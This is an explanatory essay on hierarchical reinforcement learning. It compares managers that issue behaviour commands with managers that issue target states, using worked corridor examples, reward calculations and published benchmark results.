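# Goals as actions or goals as states in hierarchical reinforcement learning: what the lower level learns and how readable the hierarchy is

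## What a manager can ask of a worker

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the agent into levels. In the usual two-level design, a high-level policy (the manager) issues a command every few steps, and a low-level policy (the worker) uses that command to choose the agent's basic actions. A command can name something to do, such as "go right" or "use skill 3", or a state to bring about, such as "be at cell 5". Researchers have built working systems with both kinds of command and with several forms in between. The form of the commands affects what the worker learns and how much a person can tell about the agent's next moves by reading them.

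### States, actions and reward

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For a robot, that might be its position, its joint angles and the positions of nearby objects. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. When the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, this setup is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

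The agent's objective is a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates its effect. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, at the end of a 15-step route and about 0.84 at the end of a 17-step route, so the quicker route is worth slightly more. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Many learning algorithms estimate the discounted sum of rewards for each action in each state, assuming that the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. This estimate is the action's Q-value.

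The two-level agent repeats this loop at two speeds. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest version. Every c steps, the manager observes the state and issues a command. For the next c steps, the worker receives both the state and the command, and acts. The manager's return for each command is the sum of the task reward (the environment's reward for the overall task) over those c steps. The paper's standard setting was c = 10, so the manager made a tenth as many decisions as the worker.

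In principle, an agent that observes the full state doesn't need a hierarchy, because a single policy that decides afresh at every step can already be optimal. The reasons for using one are practical. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) lists better exploration, easier credit assignment (working out which decisions led to an outcome) and the reuse of skills across tasks. Nachum and colleagues tried to separate such benefits on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, and found that most of the gain came from exploration. Klissarov and colleagues add that people may also find a hierarchy easier to follow, since an observer can learn much more from "reach the stairs" than from the forces at a robot's joints. They note that only some hierarchical methods provide this benefit.

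### Options

The most widely used formal account of a behaviour command comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. Their unit is the option, a course of action that can last several steps. It has three parts:

- a start set *I*, the states in which the option is available;
- a policy π, which selects actions while the option runs;
- a stopping rule β, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

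Their example is an option for opening a door. Its start set contains only states where a door is present, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and its stopping rule ends the option once the door is open. An ordinary action is also an option, one that always stops after one step.

Sutton and colleagues then prove that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options becomes a semi-Markov decision process when the decision-maker chooses only among those options and runs each to its end. A semi-Markov decision process is the same kind of problem, except that actions take varying amounts of time. The existing methods for learning and planning therefore still apply, with options in place of actions.

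The best-known illustration of options is a grid of four rooms joined by hallway cells. Each room has two options, which take the agent from anywhere in the room to one or the other of its two hallway cells. When the goal was a hallway cell, planning with these eight options produced an optimal policy after two rounds of computation. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not fully solve the task, because they all end at hallways. Adding the single-step moves back to the set fixed this. In general, a manager can only get what some command or sequence of commands can produce.

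### Goal-conditioned policies

The other standard approach is to use a single worker that takes a goal as an extra input. Its policy is called goal-conditioned because it maps a state and a goal to an action, whereas an ordinary policy uses only the state. One neural network can therefore handle a very large number of commands, including some that never came up in training.

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give each goal g a test f_g that returns 1 for the states that satisfy it and 0 for all others. If g specifies the whole state, the test is whether s = g. But a goal may specify only part of the state. If a state is a point (x, y) on a plane, the goal "x = 4" is satisfied anywhere along a vertical line, and the worker is free to end at any y. Their robot-arm experiments used partial goals. The state included the angles and velocities of all the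 arm's joints as well as the object's position and motion, while the goal gave only the desired position of a box or puck, within a fixed tolerance. The arm's final pose did not affect whether the goal was satisfied.

The goal space is the set of features that a goal can specify. In the robot-arm case, it had three dimensions, far fewer than the state.

### What separates the two kinds of command

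The manager treats an option number and a target state the same way. It selects either one as an output and learns to predict its consequences. In the 2019 comparison, Nachum and colleagues use one training rule for the manager in both designs; the symbol for the manager's action stands for an option's number in one and for a goal in the other. In the earlier *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Nachum, Lee and colleagues call the manager's output a "high-level action (or goal)".

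Every command, then, is formally an action of the manager, so "goals as actions" and "goals as states" differ in what the command refers to and what the worker is rewarded for. In the 2019 comparison, the manager in the options design picked one of several separate workers for the next c steps, and each worker learned from the task reward. The goal-conditioned design had a single worker, which learned from an intrinsic reward, computed inside the agent for following commands. Here that reward was minus the distance between the agent and the goal. Nothing in the options design ties option 3, for example, to a particular place or movement. It comes to mean whatever behaviour helped with the task. Such options can also collapse, with one of them running the whole time or a new one starting at every step.

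*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, defines a goal as a compact representation paired with a function that measures progress towards it. The progress function determines what counts as success, and the trained policy determines what the agent does to get there. By this definition, the number 5 in a manager's output is only a code until the worker's reward depends on closeness to cell 5, which makes it a target state.

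The names of the two frameworks do not reliably show whether a system uses behaviour commands or target states. The hallway options in the four-room grid are options in the full formal sense, yet each has a target cell. Murphy treats goal-conditioned learning as a special case of options, with one option per goal that is available everywhere and stops when the state is similar enough to the goal. The worker's reward function is usually a better guide than the paper's title.

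### The feudal maze

An early hierarchy of this kind, described in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993), mixed the two forms of command. Its agent had to find an unknown goal in a maze. At level 0 the whole maze is one region. Level 1 divides it into four quarters, and each further level splits every region into four again, down to the single squares on which the agent moves. Each region has its own manager, which gives commands to the managers of the regions inside it, so a middle manager is also a worker for the level above.

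The intermediate levels have five possible commands: the compass moves N, S, E and W, and *, a command for the lower levels to search for the goal without leaving the current region. The top level has only *, since there is nowhere outside the maze to go. The bottom level has only the four moves, since the agent can't search within a single square.

These commands name both a move and a region, although they look like pure behaviour commands. In the paper's worked example, the agent is in one quarter of the maze and the instruction from above is to move South. The quarter's manager compares its choices by the length of the path to either of the two smaller regions just over the southern border. The agent completes the command by entering the neighbouring region. "South" is therefore worded as a direction but tested as a target region, which depends on where the agent starts. The star command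 fixes the region in which the agent should stay but does not specify the place it should look for. Commands also have no fixed length, because control returns to a manager only when the agent's state changes at that manager's level. In a longer version of the text, Dayan and Hinton add that the system needs a time-out for commands that a lower level cannot carry out, such as searching for the goal in the wrong region.

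Under reward hiding, one of two principles that govern what each level receives, a manager rewards its sub-manager only for doing as commanded. The sub-manager is rewarded for achieving its sub-goal even if the command was a mistake, and gets nothing if it misses the sub-goal, even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's own goal. This helps early in training, when the higher levels still give poor commands, because the lower levels can learn to navigate before the agent has ever found the goal. The options workers in the 2019 comparison, by contrast, learned directly from the task reward.

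Information hiding limits what each level can observe. A manager sees the state only at the level of detail of its own choices. A sub-manager can't observe the command its manager received from above, and the level above can't observe which choices the manager made to satisfy that command. Managers still need the conditions for satisfying a command and some measure of what it took to do so.

Dayan and Hinton note that "Sub-managers need not initially understand their managers' commands." Each component maximises its own reward in the context of the current command. After training, a command's meaning for a sub-manager is how it influences the sub-manager's choices. On this view, "South" has no built-in meaning for the worker, which matters to anyone who hopes to read the commands. It comes to mean entering the region to the south because the worker is consistently rewarded for doing so. With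 inconsistent rewards, the same label would have come to mean something else or nothing.

On a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal agent learned more slowly than an ordinary Q-learning agent at first, because many of its early actions served no command, but much faster later. The pattern was similar after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They did little to tune either system, so the curves are suggestive at best. The lower levels also learned to make moves between regions that the current goal did not require. The ordinary agent, trained to reach one destination, had no incentive to learn these moves. However, each sub-manager has to learn every command its manager might give, useful or not. The division into regions also produced some detours. At one square, for example, the trained agent headed North where South would have been better.

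The paper suggests near its end that managers could record the states that follow their commands and use those states as goals for their sub-managers. This would be a step from commands given as compass letters towards goals given as target states.

### A corridor with eleven cells

A toy example makes the difference between the two kinds of command easy to calculate. Cells run in a line from 0 to 10. The worker can move left, move right or stay, and a new command arrives every c = 5 steps. One worker receives the command "reach 5". After each move it earns minus its distance from cell 5, which is the reward rule of Nachum and colleagues in one dimension. The other receives "go right" and earns +1 for each cell it moves to the right. (It loses 1 for each cell it moves to the left; otherwise it could collect reward for ever by shuttling back and forth.)

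Suppose both workers start at cell 2 and make five moves. If a worker walks to cell 5 and stops there, its distances from cell 5 after each move are 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so "reach 5" gives it −3. If it walks on to cell 7, the distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the total is −6, so stopping is better. Under "go right" the same two routes earn 3 and 5, so walking on is better. A well-trained "reach 5" worker is therefore at cell 5 when the next command arrives, and a well-trained "go right" worker is at cell 7.

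| Start | Cells visited | Total under "reach 5" | Total under "go right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | −6 | 5 |
| 8 | 7, 6, 5, 5, 5 | −3 | −3 |
| 8 | 9, 10, 10, 10, 10 | −24 | 2 |

Discounting changes the totals but not which route has the highest total. With γ = 0.9, for instance, a worker told to "go right" gets a return of about 2.7 if it stops at cell 5 and 4.1 if it keeps walking.

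If both workers start at cell 8 instead, the "reach 5" worker walks left, while the "go right" worker walks right until it reaches the end of the corridor. When they started at cell 2, they behaved identically for the first three steps, so a person who saw only those steps could not have told which command each worker was following.

Whether a target state or an action is the better command depends on the task and on what the person watching needs to know. "Reach 5" lets that person predict where the worker will end up from anywhere in the corridor, provided that five steps are enough to get there, while "go right" lets them predict the next movement from any cell except the last. Both predictions may fail if the worker has not fully learned its reward rule.

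### From behaviour to state

Most commands in the literature fall somewhere on a line that runs from naming a behaviour to naming a state.

At the behaviour end of the range, the manager gives the worker only a skill number. You can't tell from the number alone where the agent will end up, because that depends on the policy behind it. This is useful for behaviours that have no natural end state, such as Murphy's example of driving in a circle.

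A direction goal names a change relative to the current state. It can be open-ended, like "go right", or have a definite size, as in the 2018 system of Nachum and colleagues. There the manager specifies a particular change in the agent's observations, and a fixed rule updates the remaining change after each step so that the destination stays the same. Other systems learn the space in which directions are defined. In the corridor, the command "+3" given at cell 2 has the same effect as "reach 5", and the worker stops there. Given at cell 8, it points to a cell 11 that does not exist, and the worker walks right to cell 10, much as it would under "go right". So "+3" behaves like a target state within a single command, but like a direction when the starting point changes.

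A partial target state, such as an x coordinate or the position of a box, is further along the line. It fixes some features of the outcome and leaves the rest to the worker. A full target state, at the far end, fixes every feature that the agent observes. Goals further along the line constrain the outcome more tightly, but they do not fix the route. The worker can take any path to a full target state, unless the reward penalises some paths. By contrast, a skill number with a trained policy behind it can determine each movement but leave the final state dependent on where the agent began.

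The medium of a command does not determine where it falls between action and state. Klissarov and colleagues list indices, continuous vectors, goals, programs and natural language among the things that can identify an option, and they distinguish descriptions of a procedure from descriptions of a desired outcome. Text can describe a procedure, as in "Turn left twice", or an outcome, as in "Find a red object or a wooden one", an example from Colas and colleagues that many different states satisfy. Images can also specify either, since a photograph of a laid table shows a state and an arrow drawn across a camera image shows a movement.

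Even the wording of a goal may not determine whether it specifies a state or an action. For the goal "walk to the door", a designer can reward the worker for how closely the current camera image matches the sentence, using a model that places images and text in a common space, as Murphy describes for text goals. The reward then depends on the state, so the sentence works as a target state. Another designer might train the worker to imitate recordings of people walking to doors. The sentence then labels a way of moving, and what the worker does when it is already standing at the door depends on the recordings.

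## Choosing between naming a behaviour and naming a target state

A target position cannot specify a lap around a circle, because the car ends the lap where it started. If the manager's command is to be at that spot, and the worker earns reward for being close to it, the worker does best by staying parked. Murphy gives "navigating through traffic" as another case, because the driver has to keep adjusting to the surrounding cars and no particular arrangement of them marks the task as finished. A skill number can specify either behaviour, because it can refer to any policy a designer knows how to train.

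The same gap appears when the manner of moving matters. "Reach 5" doesn't specify "slowly" or "quietly", and a worker that loses reward for every step spent away from cell 5 will hurry. A designer can sometimes close the gap by adding features to the goal. If a goal can specify speed and steering angle, then "20 km/h, wheel turned 15 degrees left" is a target state, and a car that holds it drives in a circle. But the manager must set each extra feature, and the worker must learn to control it.

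Behaviour commands have a different limit. Suppose the corridor worker has three skills: walk to cell 0, walk to cell 5 and walk to cell 10. If every skill runs to its end, no sequence of them stops at cell 7. A manager with a goal-conditioned worker can at least set cell 7 as the goal, although the worker may not get there. This limit comes partly from the fixed list of skills, since a manager restricted to a few target cells would have the same problem. Murphy criticises methods that discover a discrete set of subgoals because they give the manager no way to interpolate between those subgoals.

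### How good each hierarchy can get

Options can match the best flat policy (a single policy with no hierarchy) if the manager's list includes every basic action as a one-step option. The manager can then pick whatever action the best flat policy would have picked at each step, so the best hierarchy is at least as good, though training may still fail to find it. If the designer leaves out the basic actions, this is no longer guaranteed, and the result depends on what the longer options cover.

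Murphy describes a design in which an option's Q-value counts the task reward until the end of the task, including reward received after the option stops. The option therefore learns to leave the agent well placed for later, but it also becomes tied to that task and transfers less easily to others. The manager gains nothing by choosing long options under this design, which helps explain why some systems end up switching options constantly.

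A worker that aims only at target states has an objective that may differ from the task's. Suppose a robot has to reach a door. One route takes four steps and crosses a puddle, and the other takes six steps and stays dry. The task reward is 10 for reaching the door, minus 3 for crossing the puddle, without discounting. A worker that loses 1 for every step until it reaches the door takes the wet route, so the agent gets a task reward of 7. A flat policy or an option trained on the task reward would take the dry route and get 10.

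The manager can recover the 3 points by naming a cell on the dry route first and then the door. This works only if the goal space can specify that cell and the manager can issue a new command there. If the manager set a new target at every step, always a neighbouring cell that the worker can reliably reach, it could dictate the whole route and match the flat policy. But it would then make every decision itself, which defeats much of the purpose of having a worker.

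*Learning High-level Representations from Demonstrations* (Andersen, Vrancx and Bou-Ammar, 2018) shows that using goal-reaching workers does not hurt task performance if the task reward arrives only when the agent reaches a subgoal. Without the puddle penalty, the example meets this condition, because the quickest way to the door is then also the best. I would be wary of relying on the condition when a target leaves some features unspecified, though.

 

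A robot told only to be "at the door" may arrive quickly but facing the wall, and then lose time on the next leg. Nothing in the worker's reward discourages this. Murphy's term for such a hierarchy is recursively optimal: each level does the best it can at its own subtask, and the whole may still fall short of the best overall policy. In return, each subtask stands alone and other tasks can reuse it. (Later work has also put a bound on what a hierarchy loses through its choice of goal space.)

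Andersen and colleagues tested their method on the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many traps and few rewards. Their algorithm found moments in ten human demonstrations when the pattern of movement changed, and grouped them into subgoals. Some subgoals were positions, and one was having the key. A separate worker learned to reach each subgoal, and no worker received the task reward. The agent reached human-level performance in two million training steps and clearly beat an earlier goal-reaching hierarchy that used 2.5 million steps for pretraining alone. The game suits the condition fairly well, since its first reward comes from picking up the key.

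### Subgoal options, where the two forms meet

Some options, called subgoal options, end in the same place wherever they start. In the corridor, "walk right until you hit the end" finishes at cell 10 from both cell 2 and cell 8, whereas "walk right for five steps" finishes at cell 7 from cell 2 and at cell 10 from cell 8. The manager can therefore predict the outcome of the first option from its number as well as it could from the target state "cell 10".

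Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, make this exact. Let Im(X, o) be the set of states in which option o might end if it starts somewhere in the set X. Let Effect(o) be the set of all states in which it might end from anywhere in its start set I. The strong subgoal condition is

Effect(o) = Im(X, o) for every non-empty X within I.

For the five-step walk, Effect(o) contains cells 5 to 10, while Im({2}, o) contains only cell 7, so the condition fails. A weaker version of the condition lets the two sets differ as long as the difference never affects whether the agent can be sure it can start a given option next.

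Planning with subgoal options is easy. The designer draws a graph with one point per option and an arrow from option i to option j whenever every state in Effect(i) lies in the start set of j. A plan is a path through this graph, so the planner can ignore the robot's detailed state. However, such plans can guarantee only a narrow range of outcomes. A goal is feasible only if it contains the whole effect set of some option, so the goal "cell 7" is infeasible when the options end at cells 0, 5 and 10.

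Many behaviours fail the condition but can be modified to meet it. "Walk through the door you are facing", for example, takes the robot to different rooms depending on where it starts. If the building has only a few doors, Konidaris and colleagues suggest splitting the option into one for each door, and each of these may then satisfy the condition. After the split, someone reading the commands sees a named door instead of a phrase that depends on where the robot is standing.

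A robot in a room full of objects can't put every object in a chosen place at once. For this case, Konidaris and colleagues define abstract subgoal options, which set some features to fixed values and leave the others unchanged. A partial target state also fixes some features but doesn't constrain the rest, so a worker told only where to put a box is free to knock over a cup on the way. An abstract subgoal option that moves the box by definition leaves the cup where it was, but a designer still has to train an option that has this property.

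In *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Rafati and Noelle (2018) point out that some researchers use the word "option" for an extended action and others use it for a subgoal, meaning a specific state. Rafati and Noelle themselves use it only for a move from one set of states to another, such as going from room 1 to room 2.

### Feudal Networks and direction goals

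*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known system that uses direction goals. Its manager and worker share a neural network that turns the screen image into a list of features. The manager uses these features to compute a latent state s, a learned summary whose coordinates have no hand-assigned meaning. It then outputs a goal vector g of length 1, which specifies a direction in the latent space but not a target state.

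At every step, the manager issues a goal, which is an arrow giving a direction for the next c = 10 steps. The worker sums the recent goals, so its instructions change smoothly, and a learned linear map compresses the sum into 16 numbers. The worker also computes 16 numbers for each basic action. It scores the action by taking the dot product of the two lists, then converts the scores into probabilities. The linear map has no constant term, because with one, training could have produced the same 16 numbers whatever the goals were, and the worker could have ignored the manager. This design ensures that the goals affect the worker's actions, but it doesn't ensure that the agent moves in the direction of the arrow.

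That is the job of the intrinsic reward:

rᵢₙₜ(t) = (1/c) × the sum, for i = 1 to c, of cos(s(t) − s(t−i), g(t−i))

For each of the last ten steps, the rule compares the arrow issued then with how the latent state has moved since. The cosine is 1 if the two directions agree, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the latent space had two dimensions and the goal was (1, 0). Movements of (3, 4) and (30, 40) would both score 3/5, or 0.6, because distance doesn't count. The "go right" worker in the corridor got more reward for each extra cell, whereas under the cosine rule moves of one cell and five cells would both score 1.

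The worker learns from the task reward as well as this intrinsic reward. It maximises R + αRᵢₙₜ, where R is the return from the task, Rᵢₙₜ is the return from the intrinsic reward and α is a weight between 0 and 1. This is less strict than Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding.

The manager learns by a rule of its own:

change in g(t) ∝ A(t) × the gradient of cos(s(t+c) − s(t), g(t))

Here A(t), the advantage, is the agent's return minus the manager's value estimate. Suppose the arrow pointed east, the agent drifted north over the next ten steps, and the return was higher than estimated. The update then turns the arrow towards north. If the return had been lower than estimated, the update would have turned the arrow away from north. The gradient changes only the goal and treats the latent states as fixed, because otherwise training could improve the manager's score by distorting the latent space.

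Vezhnevets and colleagues justify this rule by treating the manager as if it chose transitions directly. This assumes that the agent's movements follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, a bell-like clustering around the direction the manager sets. The assumption may not hold early in training, but the intrinsic reward pushes the worker towards satisfying it. The manager's learning rule therefore becomes better justified as the worker follows the manager's directions more closely.

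Because the whole network is differentiable, the designers could have trained the manager more easily by passing gradients back from the worker's actions. They declined because the goals would then have lost "any semantic meaning" and become internal variables like any others in the network. The goal vector would take whatever value led the worker to rewarding actions, with nothing tying it to a direction of movement. A person could still study such a vector, but would have no reason to expect the agent to move along it.

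Vezhnevets and colleagues tested this choice against several alternatives. One kept the same architecture but trained the goals with the worker's gradients and dropped the intrinsic reward. Another trained the manager with an ordinary policy gradient, as if the goal were a basic action. A third used absolute goals, which name a point in the latent space, and adjusted the worker's reward to match. They report learning curves but no table of scores, and describe the alternatives as "significantly inferior" to the full system. A fourth version, whose worker received only the intrinsic reward, did better than these three but fell short of the full system.

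The paper argues that a worker can shift the latent state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. A direction can also be useful in many places. For example, the same direction can mean "swim up for air" over much of the sea. Both points are plausible, and the learning curves are consistent with them. But the latent space was changing during training, which may make goals specified as points especially hard to follow. The experiment doesn't show how absolute goals would compare in a fixed space such as x and y coordinates.

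On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Feudal Network solved the first room in fewer than 200 epochs (an epoch is a million training steps) and later scored up to 2,600 points. A flat agent with a recurrent memory took more than 300 epochs to reach 400 points, the score for solving that room, and stayed there until about epoch 900. On *Frostbite*, the best Feudal Network outscored the rest by a factor of seven. The flat agent did better on *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*.

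The closest comparison with behaviour commands is Option-Critic, which learns options and the manager's choices together from the task reward. The Feudal Network scored about the same as Option-Critic on *Seaquest*, twice as much on *Ms. Pacman*, more than three times as much on *Zaxxon* and more than twenty times as much on *Asterix*. These ratios are weak evidence about the form of the command, because Vezhnevets and colleagues took Option-Critic's scores from its original paper and built their own system on a much stronger underlying learning method.

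### Looking at what the commands do

Vezhnevets and colleagues also examined the learned goals. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, they took the arrow from each time step, found the later frame that lay closest to its direction, and counted how often each frame was the best match. The highest counts fell on useful waypoints, including the ladder and the key, which earlier researchers had chosen by hand as subgoals. This is encouraging, but the search always returns a best match, however poor, and only from places the agent later visited, so it can't reveal arrows that the worker failed to follow.

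A more informative test used *Seaquest*, a submarine game. The experimenters recorded goals from normal play, fed the worker a single goal for a whole episode and mapped where the submarine went. Different goals produced different maps, and one sent the submarine up for air. In a simulated water maze, holding different random goals fixed for 200 steps also produced distinct paths from the same starting point. Because the experimenters deliberately varied only the goal, these tests show that it changed what the worker did.

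Although the command names a direction, the *Seaquest* maps showed the submarine gathering in particular areas. The reason may be the same as in the corridor, where a worker that keeps going right ends up at the right-hand wall. A person looking at the maps might conclude that the command names a place, and would then mispredict the worker's first few moves from a different starting point. Murphy also doubts that people can easily interpret goals that are latent vectors, though researchers disagree about this.

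A further experiment tested whether what the manager had learned would still help when the basic actions changed. Atari agents usually repeat each chosen action four times. Vezhnevets and colleagues took an agent trained that way, lengthened the manager's timescale by a factor of four and continued training without the repetition. The transferred agent learned better than all the alternatives, including a Feudal Network trained from scratch. This supports commands that describe changes in state, since they can remain useful when the low-level actions change. However, only the timing of the actions changed here, and a new robot body would be a much harder test.

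### Searching over states instead of macro-actions

More recent systems often replace the trained manager with a search. Before acting, they try out plans inside a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. In *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) introduced ID-WM, whose high level proposes nearby states. They argue that earlier hierarchies built on macro-actions (compressed sequences of actions) or learned skill codes give the planner a space that is hard to search.

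The high-level model is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic sample through many small corrections. Given the current state and a noise vector z, it produces a state that the agent could reach about 25 environment steps later, and a different z gives a different reachable state. The planner tries 300 sequences of five noise vectors, keeps the 30 whose final predicted states lie closest to the goal, samples new sequences around those and repeats. The five predicted states become the targets. For each target, the planner uses a low-level world model to search in the same way for actions that reach it.

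Formally, then, the high level chooses an action, z, while the low level receives a state. This helps because most ordinary noise vectors lead to a state that resembles a real neighbour of the current one, so the search wastes less effort on impossible jumps. The search can still exploit extreme values of z, so Zhou and colleagues add a penalty for these, which consistently raised the success rate.

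ID-WM was tested in three simulated environments: a pair of rooms joined by a door (Wall), mazes of several sizes, and PushT, in which the agent has to push a T-shaped block to a given position and finish in the right place itself. The data contained no rewards. The baselines were a flat imitation policy, a flat world-model planner, a planner that generates whole trajectories at once, and two hierarchies that also use intermediate states as subgoals. Averaged over the six settings in the main comparison, ID-WM succeeded 96% of the time, the imitation policy 69% and the flat world-model planner 41%. The paper's headline gains of 38.5% and 135% are ID-WM's relative improvements over the imitation policy and the flat planner.

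Both headline gains are measured against flat baselines, so neither isolates the effect of the command's form. The comparison with the flat planner measures the value of the hierarchy, and a check on computing time supports this interpretation. When Zhou and colleagues let the flat planner replan three times as often on PushT with random goals, its success rate rose only from 21% to 28%, compared with 77% for ID-WM.

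The comparison with HWM comes closest to isolating the effect of the command. HWM, described in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), searches over macro-actions at its high level. The success rates on PushT were as follows.

| PushT setting | Flat world model | HWM (macro-actions) | ID-WM (nearby states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State input, fixed goal | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
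| State input, random goal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| State input, augmented data, fixed goal | 0.10 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| State input, augmented data, random goal | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Images, goal 25 steps away | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Images, goal 50 steps away | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Images, goal 75 steps away | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Images, random goal | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

Macro-actions did slightly better with images and a nearby goal. In every other setting, the state-proposing planner did better, usually by a lot. With state input, random goals and the original data, HWM did no better than the flat planner, so having two levels was not enough by itself to improve performance.

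Even this test is imperfect. HWM's planner searches over macro-actions but then passes the first predicted state down as a subgoal, so the low level receives a target state in both systems. The systems differ in the space the high level searches and the type of model it uses. Zhou and colleagues also had to reimplement HWM because the relevant version had no public code. The result is good evidence for searching over reachable states, but only weak evidence about what the low level should receive.

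The spacing of the targets has a large effect. For PushT with augmented data and random goals, a chain of 25 very close targets succeeded 6% of the time, while five targets spaced further apart over the same total distance succeeded 96% of the time. Good targets also do not ensure an efficient route. In the medium maze, successful runs took ID-WM 164 steps on average, against 34 for one of the subgoal-based baselines, which had learned a value function. ID-WM's planner scores only how close the last predicted state is to the goal, so the score does not favour short paths. All the tasks also consist of putting things in places, which suits target states.

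### Image changes and motor patterns as training signals

*From Pixels to Tokens* (Lin, Li and colleagues, May 2026) compares descriptions of outcomes with descriptions of movements more directly, although it involves no manager. The team worked with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a text instruction into robot movements. They trained such a model to predict an extra code, called a latent action, alongside the movements. An image-based code summarises how the camera image changes over a short period, while an action-based code summarises the motor commands over a short period.

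These codes are training signals. When the robot runs, the model produces its movements in a single pass, without a separate manager choosing codes for a worker to carry out. The study therefore shows which description is more useful for a model to learn to predict, but it is only indirect evidence about which works better as a command. An image-based code also describes a change, so it is closer to a direction goal than to a full target state.

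Lin and colleagues tested three ways of using image-based codes and one way of using action-based codes with the same underlying model. On LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tasks with many stages, the model succeeded 85.8% of the time without codes, between 94.2% and 96.6% with image-based codes, and 92.6% with action-based codes. Action-based codes had the highest average across four tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark that includes work with two arms. The model averaged 60.5% without codes, between 70.5% and 73.8% with image-based codes, and 78.0% with action-based codes.

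The cleanest comparison is between the two versions that train the model to predict the codes directly as discrete tokens. The image-based version led by 4 points on LIBERO-Long and trailed by about 6 on RoboTwin. On a real robot arm that had to pick up objects in unfamiliar scenes, it scored 67, the other version scored 50, and the model without codes scored 17. Each real-robot score comes from ten attempts per object, so the gap could easily be smaller or larger in a bigger test.

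Lin and colleagues conclude that image-based codes suit long tasks and new scenes, while action-based codes suit complex movement. The average scores fit this conclusion, but results on individual tasks are less consistent. On the RoboTwin task of picking up two bottles, which needs coordinated arms, an image-based version scored 78% and the action-based version 64%. A designer could therefore take the overall pattern as a reason to test both kinds of code before choosing one.

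### What speaks for each form

| Form of command | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour command | It can specify a manner of moving or a motion with no end state. With every basic action on the list, options can match the best flat policy. Action-based codes helped most on average in the RoboTwin tests of Lin and colleagues. | The manager can't get an outcome that no skill or sequence of skills produces. The end state may depend on where the worker starts. |
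| Subgoal option | Its number predicts the end state from anywhere in its start set, which makes planning simple. | The list limits the outcomes that a plan can guarantee, and some behaviours have no fixed end state. |
| Direction goal | One command can be useful in many places. It beat absolute goals in the learned space of Vezhnevets and colleagues. | It does not say where the worker will stop, and a cosine reward ignores distance. |
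| Target state | It can ask for outcomes that no one listed in advance. Searching over reachable states beat searching over macro-actions in most of the tests by Zhou and colleagues. | It leaves the route open, and the worker's route may cost task reward. It can't express a behaviour whose defining features lie outside the goal space. |

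## Choosing which features of the state a goal may mention

The choice of goal space determines which features of the state the worker learns to control. When a goal specifies only some features, the worker is free to change the rest, and training will favour any such change that gets it to the goal sooner.

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup along the corridor from cell 2 towards cell 8, and the command lasts five steps. Walking covers one cell per step and keeps the cup full. Running covers two cells per step and spills the cup at once. The goal specifies only a position, and after each step the worker receives a reward of minus its distance from cell 8. If it walks, its distances are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total reward of −15. If it runs, they are 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0, for a total of −6, so it runs. The worker has learned its reward rule exactly, so the spill is not a failure of training.

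Now the designer adds the cup to the goal, and each step with a spilled cup costs the worker w. Running earns −6 − 5w and walking still earns −15, so walking is better only when w exceeds 9/5, or 1.8. (Walking part of the way and then running is never the best choice.)

| Penalty w | Walking | Running | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | −6 | Runs |
| 1 | −15 | −11 | Runs |
| 2 | −15 | −16 | Walks |

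With w = 1, the robot spills the cup even though the goal includes it. It is easy to set w too low by mistake, because w often depends on the feature's units. If the distance adds up the differences in each feature, a cup recorded as 1 when full and 0 when empty gives w = 1, while the same cup recorded as holding 2 decilitres gives w = 2. The threshold also depends on the length of the command. Over ten steps, the total penalty is still 15 for walking but 6 + 10w for running, so any w above 0.9 is enough to make the robot walk.

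### Full states and hand-picked features

A designer who puts every feature of the state in the goal to protect the cup turns one task into many goals. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) illustrate this problem in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* with a robot that has to grab a cup from a cluttered table. A goal that specifies the whole scene also fixes the position of every other object. With five other objects and ten possible places for each, "hold the cup" becomes 100,000 different goals. Some of them may be impossible to reach, and practice on one may not help with another. If the state is a camera image, the manager also has to produce an entire target image.

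The usual alternative is for the designer to pick a few features, such as the robot's x and y coordinates. This often works well, but the designer must know in advance which features matter. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* describes a three-level hierarchy that postpones part of the decision. The top level picks which features the goal will cover, the second level sets target values for them, and a pretrained skill moves the robot.

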